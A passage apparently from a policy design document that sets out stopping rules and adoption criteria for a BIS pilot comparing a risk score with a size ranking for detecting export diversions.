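- BIS pauses it if reviews delay innocent operators' shipments by more than a total number of days set beforehand.
- BIS doesn't stop early because the score seems to be winning. Checking the results five times at the usual 5% standard would give a useless score about a 14% chance of appearing to succeed.

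The final count would come two years after the start, once 12 months had passed since the last alerts. BIS should adopt the score if it found more verified diversions than the size ranking and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. If the score found more but the interval included zero, BIS should extend the pilot. If the score found no more, BIS should drop it and keep the simpler size ranking.
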